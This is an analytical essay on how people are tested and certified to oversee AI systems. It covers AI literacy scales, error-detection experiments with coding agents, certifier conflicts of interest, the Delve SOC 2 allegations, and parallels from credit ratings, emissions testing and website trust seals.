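Researchers have studied AI literacy for longer than oversight, so their tests are a fair indication of how mature measurement is. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) assessed 22 studies of 16 scales. Thirteen of the scales use self-ratings, and three test knowledge. No study had examined measurement error, so nobody could say how far a score might be from the person's true level. Lintner did not assess criterion validity because the field had no accepted measure to compare the scales with.

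SAIL4ALL was the only one of the three tests meant for the general public. It has 56 statements, and 619 people took the true-or-false version. The part on what AI can do had poor internal consistency, so its statements did not appear to measure one thing. That topic is close to Article 14's requirement that overseers understand a system's capacities and limitations. Lintner also saw signs that scores bunched near the top, which makes it hard to tell people apart.

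Self-ratings are a poor substitute for tests. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of newer work, Verí (2026) pooled three studies in which the same people rated their AI literacy and took a test. The correlation was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On that estimate, self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores. The exact figure is uncertain because the three studies come from one research programme with German-speaking adults, and the largest has an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics.

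*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found a weak link between self-rated and tested AI literacy, using different participants and a different questionnaire. In that study, 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers answered 15 self-rating items and 25 multiple-choice questions. Correlations between parts of the two measures ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, according to Verí. Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so a certifier could not fix the problem by lowering every self-rating. However, Ang (2026) found that health care workers who rated their own AI literacy more highly scored higher on a new literacy scale. The difference was statistically significant, but significance does not show how closely two measures agree.

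Verí describes GLAT, a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI. Its scores predicted people's performance on chatbot tasks better than their self-ratings did. This is criterion evidence, and a quiz with the same support would be of some use to an employer. But using a chatbot well is a different task from catching another system's mistakes. Verí found no validated test that covers the full set of skills needed to supervise AI agents, which include limiting an agent's permissions, recovering from errors and checking its work independently.

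### What helps people catch errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured error detection directly. In the experiment, 36 people with basic or better Python skills each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers told participants in advance that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

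Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's sincere statement that she checked the output and found it satisfactory is therefore weak evidence that the output is right.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds in recruitment, the recruiter's knowledge of hiring would protect applicants better than the knowledge of AI that most of the courses on sale teach.

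Seeing a visible failure helped participants fix silent defects only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and overall people did about as well after a visible failure as before one (40% against 39%). Still, these results give little support to the idea that a single reminder about automation bias in a training room would keep someone alert for months.

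Feedback looks more promising. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while confidence barely changed. Everyone received the feedback, so practice alone might explain the rise. The result still fits the advice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that training for overseers should include cases known to be wrong. A slide course with a quiz normally lacks such cases.

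*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that, in older findings, the benefits of training overseers or showing them how confident the system is appear inconsistent. Peh and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. So a seller can't assume that more training or information improves detection, and has to measure the effect of its own course.

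The coding experiment also suggests that activity may be a poor sign of care. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Logging software that treats frequent clicks as engagement could therefore rate a careful overseer as idle.

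### When a pass on one system does not carry over

A certificate usually names a person and a subject, such as AI oversight, rather than a particular piece of software. That would be reasonable if skill at overseeing one system carried over to others. In the coding experiment, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, even though these were short tasks in one programming language, far more alike than a recruitment tool and a credit-scoring model. Peh and colleagues report the same pattern from decades of research on practical tests, where performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so a dependable score needs many tasks.

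The software changes as well. In one of their simulations, Peh and colleagues added six facts to a task's background material without changing what a human had to do. The AI then made a particular mistake in four runs out of ten, down from nine. They conclude that changing the model changes the test, and that examiners have to check every question again. An overseer faces the same problem at work. If the recruiter has learned that her ranking tool penalises career gaps, an update may remove that fault and introduce another she has never seen, while her certificate stays valid.

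The recruiter's role can also differ from the one in the exam. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who must approve a decision before it takes effect from one who can change a decision that would otherwise go ahead. An exam that presents cases one at a time and asks whether each is right tests people in the first role. The recruiter has that role for the twenty applicants she invites. For the candidate in 140th place she has only the second, because the software has in effect rejected that person unless she looks further down the list. A high exam score does not show that she would check candidates the software ranked that low.

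The gap is wider for AI agents, which take many steps before they produce a result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people have to supervise agents while they run. An exam built on finished outputs doesn't test that supervision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also lists deskilling among the possible effects of automation, so someone who passed two years ago may be worse at the work now.

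### Competent people without authority or time

Even a valid test on the right software measures what a person can do under exam conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists time, resources and clear responsibilities, as well as knowledge and skill, among the factors that make oversight effective. The recruiter who needs her manager's signature is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to prevent it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can put people in this position, which creates an illusion of control.

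Overseer A shows how workload and targets can stop a capable person from catching errors. A rejects 212 of the 1,000 outputs, of which 196 were right. To the manager, more than nine in ten of A's interventions are mistakes that waste time. If the manager judges staff on speed, A will learn to intervene less and will act more like B, or move towards approving everything. A's ability to recognise a wrong output may be unchanged, so a repeat of the exam could give the same result while errors went through at work.

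*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that overriding a system should not harm a worker's career where the employer measures throughput. No exam can establish whether an employer meets this condition. An assessor could come closer to finding out by planting errors in the recruiter's normal workload without telling her which cases contain them. Her result would then reflect her deadlines and her manager as well as her skill, so it would also be evidence about the employer's arrangements.

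### What a buyer can see

Suppose two firms offer to certify the recruiter. One tests her with errors seeded in the output of her employer's ranking tool, measures her detection and false alarm rates, and fails a third of candidates. The other gives a quiz on the AI Act that nearly everyone passes. Both issue a certificate in human oversight. To tell the certificates apart, the employer would need to know how many wrong cases the test contained, how the seller treated false alarms, and whether anyone had compared the scores with performance at work. The product pages of the courses and exams described earlier give almost none of this information.

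Even a careful seller cannot publish everything about its test. Peh and colleagues keep their questions, marking keys and simulation transcripts secret, as exam bodies normally do, because candidates could otherwise memorise the answers. A seller with a weak test can give the same reason for withholding this material.

The employer is also unlikely to find out afterwards that it bought the wrong certificate. If the recruiter misses the candidate in 140th place, that candidate is rejected, someone else gets the job, and nothing in the company's records shows that the decision was an error. The employer could therefore keep renewing the weaker certificate for years.

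## How a certifier's income can depend on the result

An employer that can't tell a strong certificate from a weak one has to trust the certifier that issued it. The certifier's job is to report whichever result the evidence supports, so it has a conflict of interest if it stands to gain from one particular result. The conflict comes from the arrangement and exists even if no one has done anything wrong. Even an honest examiner has to decide whether the recruiter's vague remark about a career gap counts as catching the error. On a 50-question exam with a 70% pass mark, one such decision can change a fail (34 correct answers) to a pass (35). If the examiner's firm benefits when candidates pass, the examiner will probably tend to mark doubtful answers as correct, perhaps without noticing.

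A certifier in this position can still be right about a particular person, but an outsider such as an employer learns less from a pass. Suppose half of all candidates are competent. If a strict exam passes 90% of the competent candidates and 10% of the others, 90% of those who pass are competent. If a lenient exam passes 95% of the competent candidates and 70% of the others, only 58% of those who pass are competent, hardly better than the 50% the employer could have assumed without an exam.

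### The customer pays and chooses

In most of this market, the employer chooses the certifier, pays it and decides each year whether to renew. The employer wants its recruiters to pass, because a fail leaves it with a recruiter it can't assign to oversight and a record that could hurt it in a legal dispute. The certifier wants the employer to renew. If a certifier charges €200 per person to test 50 recruiters a year, correctly fails a third of them and loses the account to a more lenient rival as a result, it loses €10,000 in annual revenue.

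The certifier can make the test easier to pass before anyone marks an answer, while keeping the published pass mark at 70%. It can fill the exam with obvious errors, such as a misread date, and leave out harder ones, such as unfair rankings. It can also allow free retakes. If attempts are independent, a weak candidate with a 30% chance of passing each one has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and 83% in five. A certifier reviewing a workflow has even more discretion, because it can report the same weakness as a failure or as a recommendation.

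A certifier that charges for every attempt earns more when people fail and try again, so it has a reason to make the exam needlessly hard. Other fee terms can reward leniency, and an outsider would need to see the terms to know which incentive the certifier has.

It is still reasonable for the employer to pay, since it has the legal duty to ensure oversight and benefits from the AI system. An employer that tested its own recruiters would want good results just as much, and no outside firm would be there to disagree. Payment does more harm when the employer can also freely choose its certifier and keep the results private, because it can then discard an unfavourable report and hire someone else. This problem is best known from credit ratings.

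### Selling the course and the exam

Tonex's two-day oversight course ends in an exam that Tonex also supplies. A firm that sells both gains when its students pass, because a high pass rate helps to sell the course. The firm can raise the pass rate by taking every exam question from the slides, but a pass then shows only that the candidate remembers the course material. If many students fail, either the course is poor or the exam is hard, and changing the exam costs the firm less than improving the course.

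At IAPP, separate groups of experts develop the training and the exam. This makes it harder for the course writers to teach the answers, but IAPP still receives the fees for both. ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people, has rules on offering both training and certification.

Having the same firm train and test candidates can also be cheaper and better. Realistic cases with known errors take time to build, and a firm that has built a hundred can teach with half of them and test with the rest. The firm can also show candidates how they did, which seemed to help the programmers in the coding experiment. A separate examiner that keeps its questions secret would find it hard to offer such feedback. The conflict of interest would be smaller if someone else set the pass mark.

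### Assessing one's own advice

A consultancy such as Advisori validates oversight that it designed itself. If the assessment found the recruiter's override screen unusable, the client would want to know why it had paid for the screen. The consultancy could avoid that question by assessing only whether the client had followed the design, not whether the design was any good.

Besides having a financial interest, a consultant who assesses their own design can also repeat its oversights. If they never thought about candidates ranked below the top twenty when designing the process, they are unlikely to think of them when assessing it. Because the designer already knows the system, hiring them saves a small employer the cost of explaining it to a second firm. That is a good reason to use the designer for an internal check, but it gives a court or a customer little reason to rely on the result.

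If the assessment comes first, the incentive reverses, because a firm that also sells repairs gains from finding gaps. A score of 54 out of 100, for example, can help it sell those repairs. It is easier to give an unjustified low score for "culture" than to claim falsely that an inventory is missing.

In *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, Hodge (2026) reported on 19 November that the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, had warned audit firms not to overhype their use of AI and other advanced technology to sell additional services to clients. An auditor that hopes to sell a client more work has a reason not to upset that client over its accounts. The warning concerns audit firms, not reviews of AI oversight, but the two businesses are moving closer together. Aprio, for example, is an accounting and advisory firm that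 also certifies AI management systems.

### Providers and standard-writers

The company that makes the ranking software might offer to certify the recruiters who use it. It has an advantage because it knows where its software fails and can test people on the product itself. But a good exam would include the product's real faults, so the company would have to show its customers that the software marks people down for career gaps. It would probably prefer to test recruiters on errors caused by misuse.

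The provider also gains from a high pass rate in other ways. Employers need competent overseers under Article 26, so having certified recruiters makes it easier for them to buy the software. A low pass rate might suggest that people can't oversee the software effectively, which would raise questions about the provider's own duty under Article 14. And if a bad ranking later gets through, the provider can blame the certified recruiter for missing it.

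A certifier that helps to write a standard can influence the result before any assessment begins. CEN and CENELEC need experts in human oversight to draft their standard on it, and many such experts work for firms with products to sell. A company that sells logging software gains if the standard requires logs, and a training company gains if it requires training hours. Neither has much reason to argue for measured detection rates if its product can't produce them. Later assessments could then be honest and still measure the wrong thing. This is a general risk in writing standards, not a known fault in the draft on human oversight. Excluding everyone with a commercial interest would also exclude much of the practical knowledge.

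### Platforms that bring auditors their clients

The least obvious way a certifier's income can depend on the result involves three parties. A company buys software to prepare for an audit, and the vendor introduces the company to an auditor. The company pays the auditor, but the auditor's future income depends on the vendor.

Suppose a small audit firm has 100 clients of equal size, 80 of which were referred by one vendor. If a client who found the firm directly leaves over a bad report, the firm loses 1% of its income. If the vendor stops referring clients because its customers complain about bad reports, the firm could lose 80%. The firm may therefore be willing to upset any single client but not to risk a reputation for strictness.

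Arrangements in which a certifier's income can depend on the result are common in the market for SOC 2 reports, in which a US accountant examines a company's controls over data security and related matters. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, dozens of software vendors now serve this market, and some promise compliance in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign the reports, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, that can. Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, complained that any five reports from such sources would be the same apart from the client's logo.

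The critics have an interest too. O'Brien and the other critics quoted in the Journal of Accountancy work for firms that compete with the cheap reports, and they sit on the SOC 2 working group of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's US body. The group prepares guidance for people who use the reports. The critics may well be right about quality, but they would also gain if buyers came to distrust the cheap reports. The vendors reply that their tools make the reports more accessible and efficient. The critics partly agree, since software that collects evidence directly from a client's systems can replace dozens of screenshots.

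A second article, the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, published in April 2026, explains how the profession's ethics code applies. It says the auditor's judgement can be threatened by self-interest, such as fees tied to the vendor, or by undue influence, meaning pressure to do what the vendor wants. Either threat can arise when one vendor supplies a large share of an auditor's clients, sits in on the auditor's discussions with them or imposes a fixed deadline. The vendor may also sell the examination as part of a package and set its price, although the code requires the auditor to set the fee.

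Some contract terms directly affect the evidence. An auditor may have to pay the vendor for access to the client's records, or promise not to disparage the vendor, which could stop the auditor from telling the client about a fault in the software. If no safeguard sufficiently reduces a threat to the auditor's independence, the auditor should refuse the work, but the auditor makes that assessment and would lose the income by refusing.

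### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a US start-up that sells compliance software, of abusing this kind of arrangement. The case concerned reports on data security, not human oversight of AI. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT to build the company in 2023, and it reached a $300 million valuation, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

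In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for a former client of the company Delve and to have compared notes with people at other clients. DeepDelver mainly alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms approved them without genuine checks. The material came from a spreadsheet that was made public by mistake and linked to hundreds of draft reports. An anonymous email alerted clients to the spreadsheet in late December 2025. Kaushik, the chief executive, told them in response that human error had exposed it and that their audit reports were still valid.

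DeepDelver counted 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports that contained the same sentence about security software, which standard wording could explain. Corporate Compliance Insights summarises the allegation as 493 of the 494 reports being nearly identical, but the count alone does not show this. DeepDelver also makes the broader claim that the drafts differed only in a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart.

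Two other findings in the post are harder to explain by standard wording. First, some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict, the tests and the test results, although the clients had not yet supplied their company descriptions. Second, according to DeepDelver, in all 259 reports of the type that tests controls over a period, the auditor could not test the same four controls because nothing relevant had happened. For example, none of the 259 companies had made a significant change to key staff or their roles. If each company had even a 5% chance of such a change, independently of the others, the chance of none in 259 would be less than two in a million.

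The leaked files were drafts, so their conclusions could have been innocent placeholders for the auditors to replace after doing their own tests. The drafts can't show whether the auditors did so, but the signed reports and the auditors' working papers could.

DeepDelver alleges that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients went through one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. According to the post, the drafts already carried Accorp's licence number, ready for signature, and the supposedly US-based auditors were Indian firms operating through US shell companies. Development Corporate, an adviser's blog, reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve. If DeepDelver's figure is right, the two firms depended on Delve for a great many clients, but the figure doesn't show what share of their income came from those clients.

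If DeepDelver's account is accurate, Delve first offered a client a SOC 2 report for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor. For that sum Delve added certification to ISO 27001, an information security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the test, it would cover only $30 an hour and leave nothing for either audit. According to the post, the client got an automated scan instead of the test. Delve staff also told the client that no customer had ever failed an audit, in which case passing one would not help an outsider tell which customers meet the standard.

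DeepDelver's company was partly at fault. By the writer's own account, it adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it lacked the time to rewrite them, and it kept quiet when the software gave the company's prospective customers false answers about its security. It wanted the report so that it could win contracts. On this account, the client, the platform and the auditor all gained from a clean report, and the people whose data was at risk had no part in the transaction.

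### Delve's answer

Delve denied the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company states that it does not issue reports. It says it gives auditors access to the evidence and a draft report, and licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final version. Customers can use their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve says overlap between reports is normal because clients adopt the same set of controls, and that the pre-filled board minutes are templates that customers have to correct.

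This reply addresses the shared sentences better than the conclusions. Standard controls explain why two reports list the same test, but not why a draft would give the result before the client had described its systems. Calling the report a draft is a good defense only if the auditor went on to do the work.

Delve then offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests and put them in direct contact with their auditors, but continued to deny faking evidence. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that touched audit work. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences,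 stolen company data and used it in a smear campaign.

None of this is an admission of fabrication, but it fits poorly with Delve's first response, which described the firms in its network as established and accredited. If someone did steal the files, the theft would be relevant to the writer's motives and legal position, but it would not change what the files contain.

### What has happened since

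Investors reacted within about two weeks. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, blamed the split on a breakdown of trust and said the programme had asked Delve to leave, according to Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Kocalar described the split as a parting of ways. Insight Partners, which led Delve's $32 million funding round, deleted posts about its investment and later restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*.

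Some customers left Delve. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among those that moved to rival platforms, although Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable says it is not a Delve customer. Both could be true if Lovable had already left. Another customer, Scape, published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) a day after learning of the allegations, saying that its security controls did not depend on Delve and that it was reviewing its position. According to ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, a lawsuit over a data breach at the AI training company Mercor also names Delve, because Delve had reportedly certified another defendant's compliance.

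The AICPA posted a notice that it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state authorities, but it announced no outcome in the notice. No official finding or charge against Delve or the audit firms appears to be public, so the central claim remains an allegation.

The AICPA has also changed how it looks for the problem. US accounting firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert in which the AICPA warned reviewers that inspecting a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who see signs of trouble may compare about five engagements from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet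 professional standards.

DeepDelver, too, built the case by comparing reports across clients, which an ordinary buyer can't do. A company sees its own report, and SOC 2 reports go only to a restricted group of readers. Only a leak made it possible to compare hundreds of them. A buyer of an oversight review is no better placed to compare reports, and has no equivalent of the AICPA's peer review.

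### When a good name is worth protecting

Certifiers can reasonably reply that a certificate is worth buying only if people believe it, so a firm that passes everyone will eventually lose its customers. Wanting repeat business should therefore give certifiers a reason to be honest, even when the company they assess is paying them.

The argument holds when the expected loss from being caught exceeds the gain from leniency:

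*p* × *V* > *G*

Honesty is more profitable for a certifier only if the extra profit it would make each year by being lenient is less than the chance of being exposed that year multiplied by the value of the future business it would then lose. For example, if leniency brings in an extra €50,000 a year and exposure would lose the firm €1 million in future business, honesty is more profitable only if the yearly chance of exposure is above 5%.

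For oversight tools, *p* is probably very low, because an overseer's misses rarely come to light. Security reports are a little easier to judge, because a data breach sometimes reveals a control that never worked. But the allegations against Delve surfaced through an exposed spreadsheet, when the company already counted more than 1,700 customers.

The size of *V* depends on whether buyers would leave, and the evidence is mixed. DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies never looked at the SOC 2 report and just ticked a box. Others asked to see the penetration test and the risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals as a result. So some buyers do reject weak certificates, but these were experienced security teams who knew which documents to ask for. An employer buying its first oversight certificate doesn't know what to ask for, and may only want a certificate to keep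 on file.

Delve lost a prominent backer soon after the allegations against it became public, before any authority had ruled on them. This is evidence for the certifiers' argument about reputation, though the discipline would be harsh if the allegations turned out to be false. Some of the harm also falls on the wrong people. IANS Research warns in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that liability for a flawed certificate may rest with the companies that relied on it. KPMG, which sells audits itself, similarly says that if an auditor breaches the independence rules, the audited organisation is left with a report that nobody believes.

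A certifier must also expect to be in business long enough to lose something. The argument is strongest for firms like IAPP and DEKRA, which have established names and other services to protect. It is much weaker for a new seller of €49 courses, which can close and reopen under another name. Licensing doesn't fully solve this problem. Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, a vendor's blog post, points out that a new accounting firm can sell reports before any peer review of its work.

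Certifiers also share a reputation. Jeff Krull of the accounting firm Baker Tilly told the Journal of Accountancy that one bad SOC 2 report gets posted on social media even if there are a hundred good ones. The careless firm keeps all of its extra profit, but the damage spreads to everyone who sells the same kind of report. The applicants whom an incompetent overseer fails to protect can't switch to another certifier, because they never chose this one and probably don't know its name.

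## How competition among certifiers can lower the standard

Competition usually gives customers more of what they want for less money. An employer buying oversight certificates wants its recruiters to pass, so competing certifiers have a reason to pass more people. Economists call this a race to the bottom. It can start with honest certifiers if customers can compare pass rates more easily than exams.

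Competition can lower the standard because outsiders can't tell a strict certifier's certificate from a lenient one's. A strict certifier therefore can't charge more for being strict, but it loses customers because some of their staff fail its exam. Eventually it either relaxes the exam to keep them or leaves the market to its rivals.

### One recruiter, two pass marks

Suppose the recruiter catches 60% of the errors she meets at work. Two certifiers each give her an exam with 20 seeded errors of ordinary difficulty and the same limit on false alarms. The strict certifier wants her to catch 16 errors and the lenient one wants 12. If she has the same chance with each error, her probability of reaching a pass mark *k* is

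P(pass) = Σ C(20, *i*) × 0.6^*i* × 0.4^(20−*i*), summed from *i* = *k* to 20

where C(20, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* errors out of 20. The result is about 5% at the strict certifier and 60% at the lenient one. The table compares her with a stronger recruiter who catches 90% of errors. The last column assumes that half of all candidates are like her and half are like the stronger recruiter.

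| Pass mark, out of 20 | Catches 60% of errors: chance of passing | Catches 90% of errors: chance of passing | Share of certificate holders who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 96% | 95% |
| 15 | 13% | 99% | 89% |
| 14 | 25% | almost 100% | 80% |
| 13 | 42% | almost 100% | 71% |
| 12 | 60% | almost 100% | 63% |

A certifier would probably lower its pass mark from 16 to 12 in several steps. It might lose an account to a rival with a pass mark of 15, move to 14 to win it back, and find a year later that the rival has moved to 13. Each move undercuts the other firm by only one question, and the certifier can defend its own cuts by saying that some of the errors were unusually hard. Strong candidates hardly notice, because nearly all of them pass at any of these marks. Each cut also reduces complaints, which come from employers with weak candidates.

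If a company has 50 recruiters who each catch 60% of errors, it can expect two or three to pass at the strict certifier and about 30 at the lenient one, so it will be among the first to switch. The strict certifier keeps the employers with the best staff, so its certificate becomes more informative as its business shrinks, but this doesn't help it if outsiders treat the two certificates alike.

If retakes are unlimited and each attempt is independent, the recruiter will eventually pass both exams despite their different pass marks. She would need about 20 attempts on average at the strict certifier and fewer than two at the lenient one, or fewer still if the certifier reuses its questions. A published pass mark of 80% therefore means little without the retake rule. Her certificate would not show the pass mark, the retake rule, or how hard the errors were to catch.

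### What credit ratings add

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged borrowers throughout this period, while S&P switched in 1974. Moody's ratings were higher before the switch, but afterwards S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Differences between borrowers can't explain this, since both agencies rated the same bonds, but something else at S&P could have changed in the same year.

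Entry by a new competitor seems to have had a similar effect. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) cites Becker and Milbourn's finding that when a third credit rating agency, Fitch, entered the market, ratings rose and gave investors less accurate information. It also cites theoretical work, including a model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, in which one certifier can serve society better than two. A certifier without rivals has less reason to fear losing a customer over a strict result.

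Competition also lets a borrower collect several ratings and publish the best. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in a 2009 model that this inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. The inflation is worse for assets that are hard to value, because honest opinions about them differ more. The recruiter's employer could do the same. If three honest certifiers each test her on 20 errors, she will catch an average of 12 per exam, but the best of her three scores will average almost 14. Employers could gain even more by shopping around for workflow reviews, where assessors have more room to disagree.

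Reputation should restrain oversight certifiers less than it restrained credit rating agencies. A default eventually exposes a bad rating, but the rejection of a strong candidate may never come to light. Ratings also came from a few large firms with reputations to protect, while almost anyone can start selling an oversight course. However, regulators had written ratings into law, for example by limiting some investors to highly rated bonds, so investors had a reason to want a high rating whether or not it was accurate. No law gives oversight certificates this role, so the pressure for favourable results may be weaker.

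### Emissions tests in New York State

Vehicle emissions testing resembles the market for oversight certificates more closely. Thousands of small private businesses test cars in New York State. The driver chooses and pays the station and wants the car to pass. If the station passes it wrongly, other people breathe the exhaust.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York stations from 2007 through 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete on price, but they could attract drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. Losing a customer costs a station much more than the test fee, since most stations also do repairs. Service and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, cost more than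 $2,200 a year.

For each station, the researchers counted the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They then compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the area and year. Each additional neighbour raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed, this small increase means that slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. Pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth neighbour, and the first had roughly three times the average effect.

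Stations close together might pass more cars for a reason other than competition, such as mechanics learning tricks from one another. To check this, the researchers looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans. These stations had no outside customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours.

A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which recover only after the car has been driven for a while. The test rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made the trick harder on the newer cars. Each additional neighbouring station raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The same stations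 tested both groups and drivers paid in the same way, so the stricter rule appears to have been enough to stop competition from raising pass rates.

A certifier that has to use somebody else's cases and marking key for its oversight exam may have fewer ways to help a customer pass than one that writes its own.

Bennett and colleagues' estimates only partly support their conclusion that new stations lead the race to the bottom. Each additional neighbour raised the pass rate of stations in their first year by about 0.29 percentage points, four times the effect on established stations. But without neighbours, new stations had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than established ones. On these figures, a new station would become more lenient than an established one only with five or more neighbours, and the average station had fewer than two.

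The study is observational, unlike the experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and competition explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older exhaust test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. The effect of competition appeared despite enforcement by New York, which carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010. After these checks and complaints from drivers, it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Most sellers of oversight courses face no comparable inspections.

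The fixed price is another difference. Bennett and colleagues expected illegal leniency to be most attractive where businesses can't compete on price. Oversight certifiers can cut their prices, so they can win customers without passing more of them. But a certifier that halves its price has less money to build realistic cases.

### Website trust seals

Every driver needs a pass in emissions testing, but oversight certificates are voluntary, so it also matters who chooses to buy one. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examines which websites buy seals meant to reassure visitors about privacy. The best-known seller, TRUSTe, charged websites up to $7,999 a year.

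Edelman tests whether a seal carries useful information with a simple condition:

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

If untrustworthy sites are more likely than trustworthy ones to have a seal, visitors who see it should trust the site less. Edelman looked for this pattern among about half a million popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software checked sites for spam, spyware and similar problems. TRUSTe's seal fit the pattern, since TRUSTe had certified 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. Of the sites with its seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

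Sites with sign-up forms or downloads have more ways to fail such checks and may also be more likely to buy a seal. Edelman repeated the comparison among only those sites, and TRUSTe's members still did worse. The likely explanation is adverse selection, in which the customers with the most to hide are the most eager to buy. A dubious site gains more from a seal than Microsoft does. Similarly, an employer with doubtful oversight may gain more from a certificate than one whose logs already show good results.

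TRUSTe rarely revoked a certification. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked two in ten years, and that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. Outsiders found the violations that came to light, as in the Delve case. Some of TRUSTe's rules also repeated existing legal duties, such as its first rule, which required a way to unsubscribe from emails, as US federal law already did.

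Edelman explains how a worthless seal can survive for years before losing its customers if users learn slowly. TRUSTe began with trustworthy companies, whose good name made the seal attractive to worse ones. None of its 28 certified sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but the untrustworthy share rose to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman could not observe sites' past behaviour, so he judged the early members by their later conduct. The figures therefore show a change in which sites joined, not in how any site behaved.

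TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every site had to make changes before receiving the seal. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's results, because a certifier can reject one applicant in eight and still certify a bad group if enough bad sites apply. A better defence is that the study measured something TRUSTe did not certify. The seal covered privacy practices, and a site could follow its stated policy while sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman replies in effect that visitors take a seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Edelman also sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, whose business was warning people about unsafe sites.

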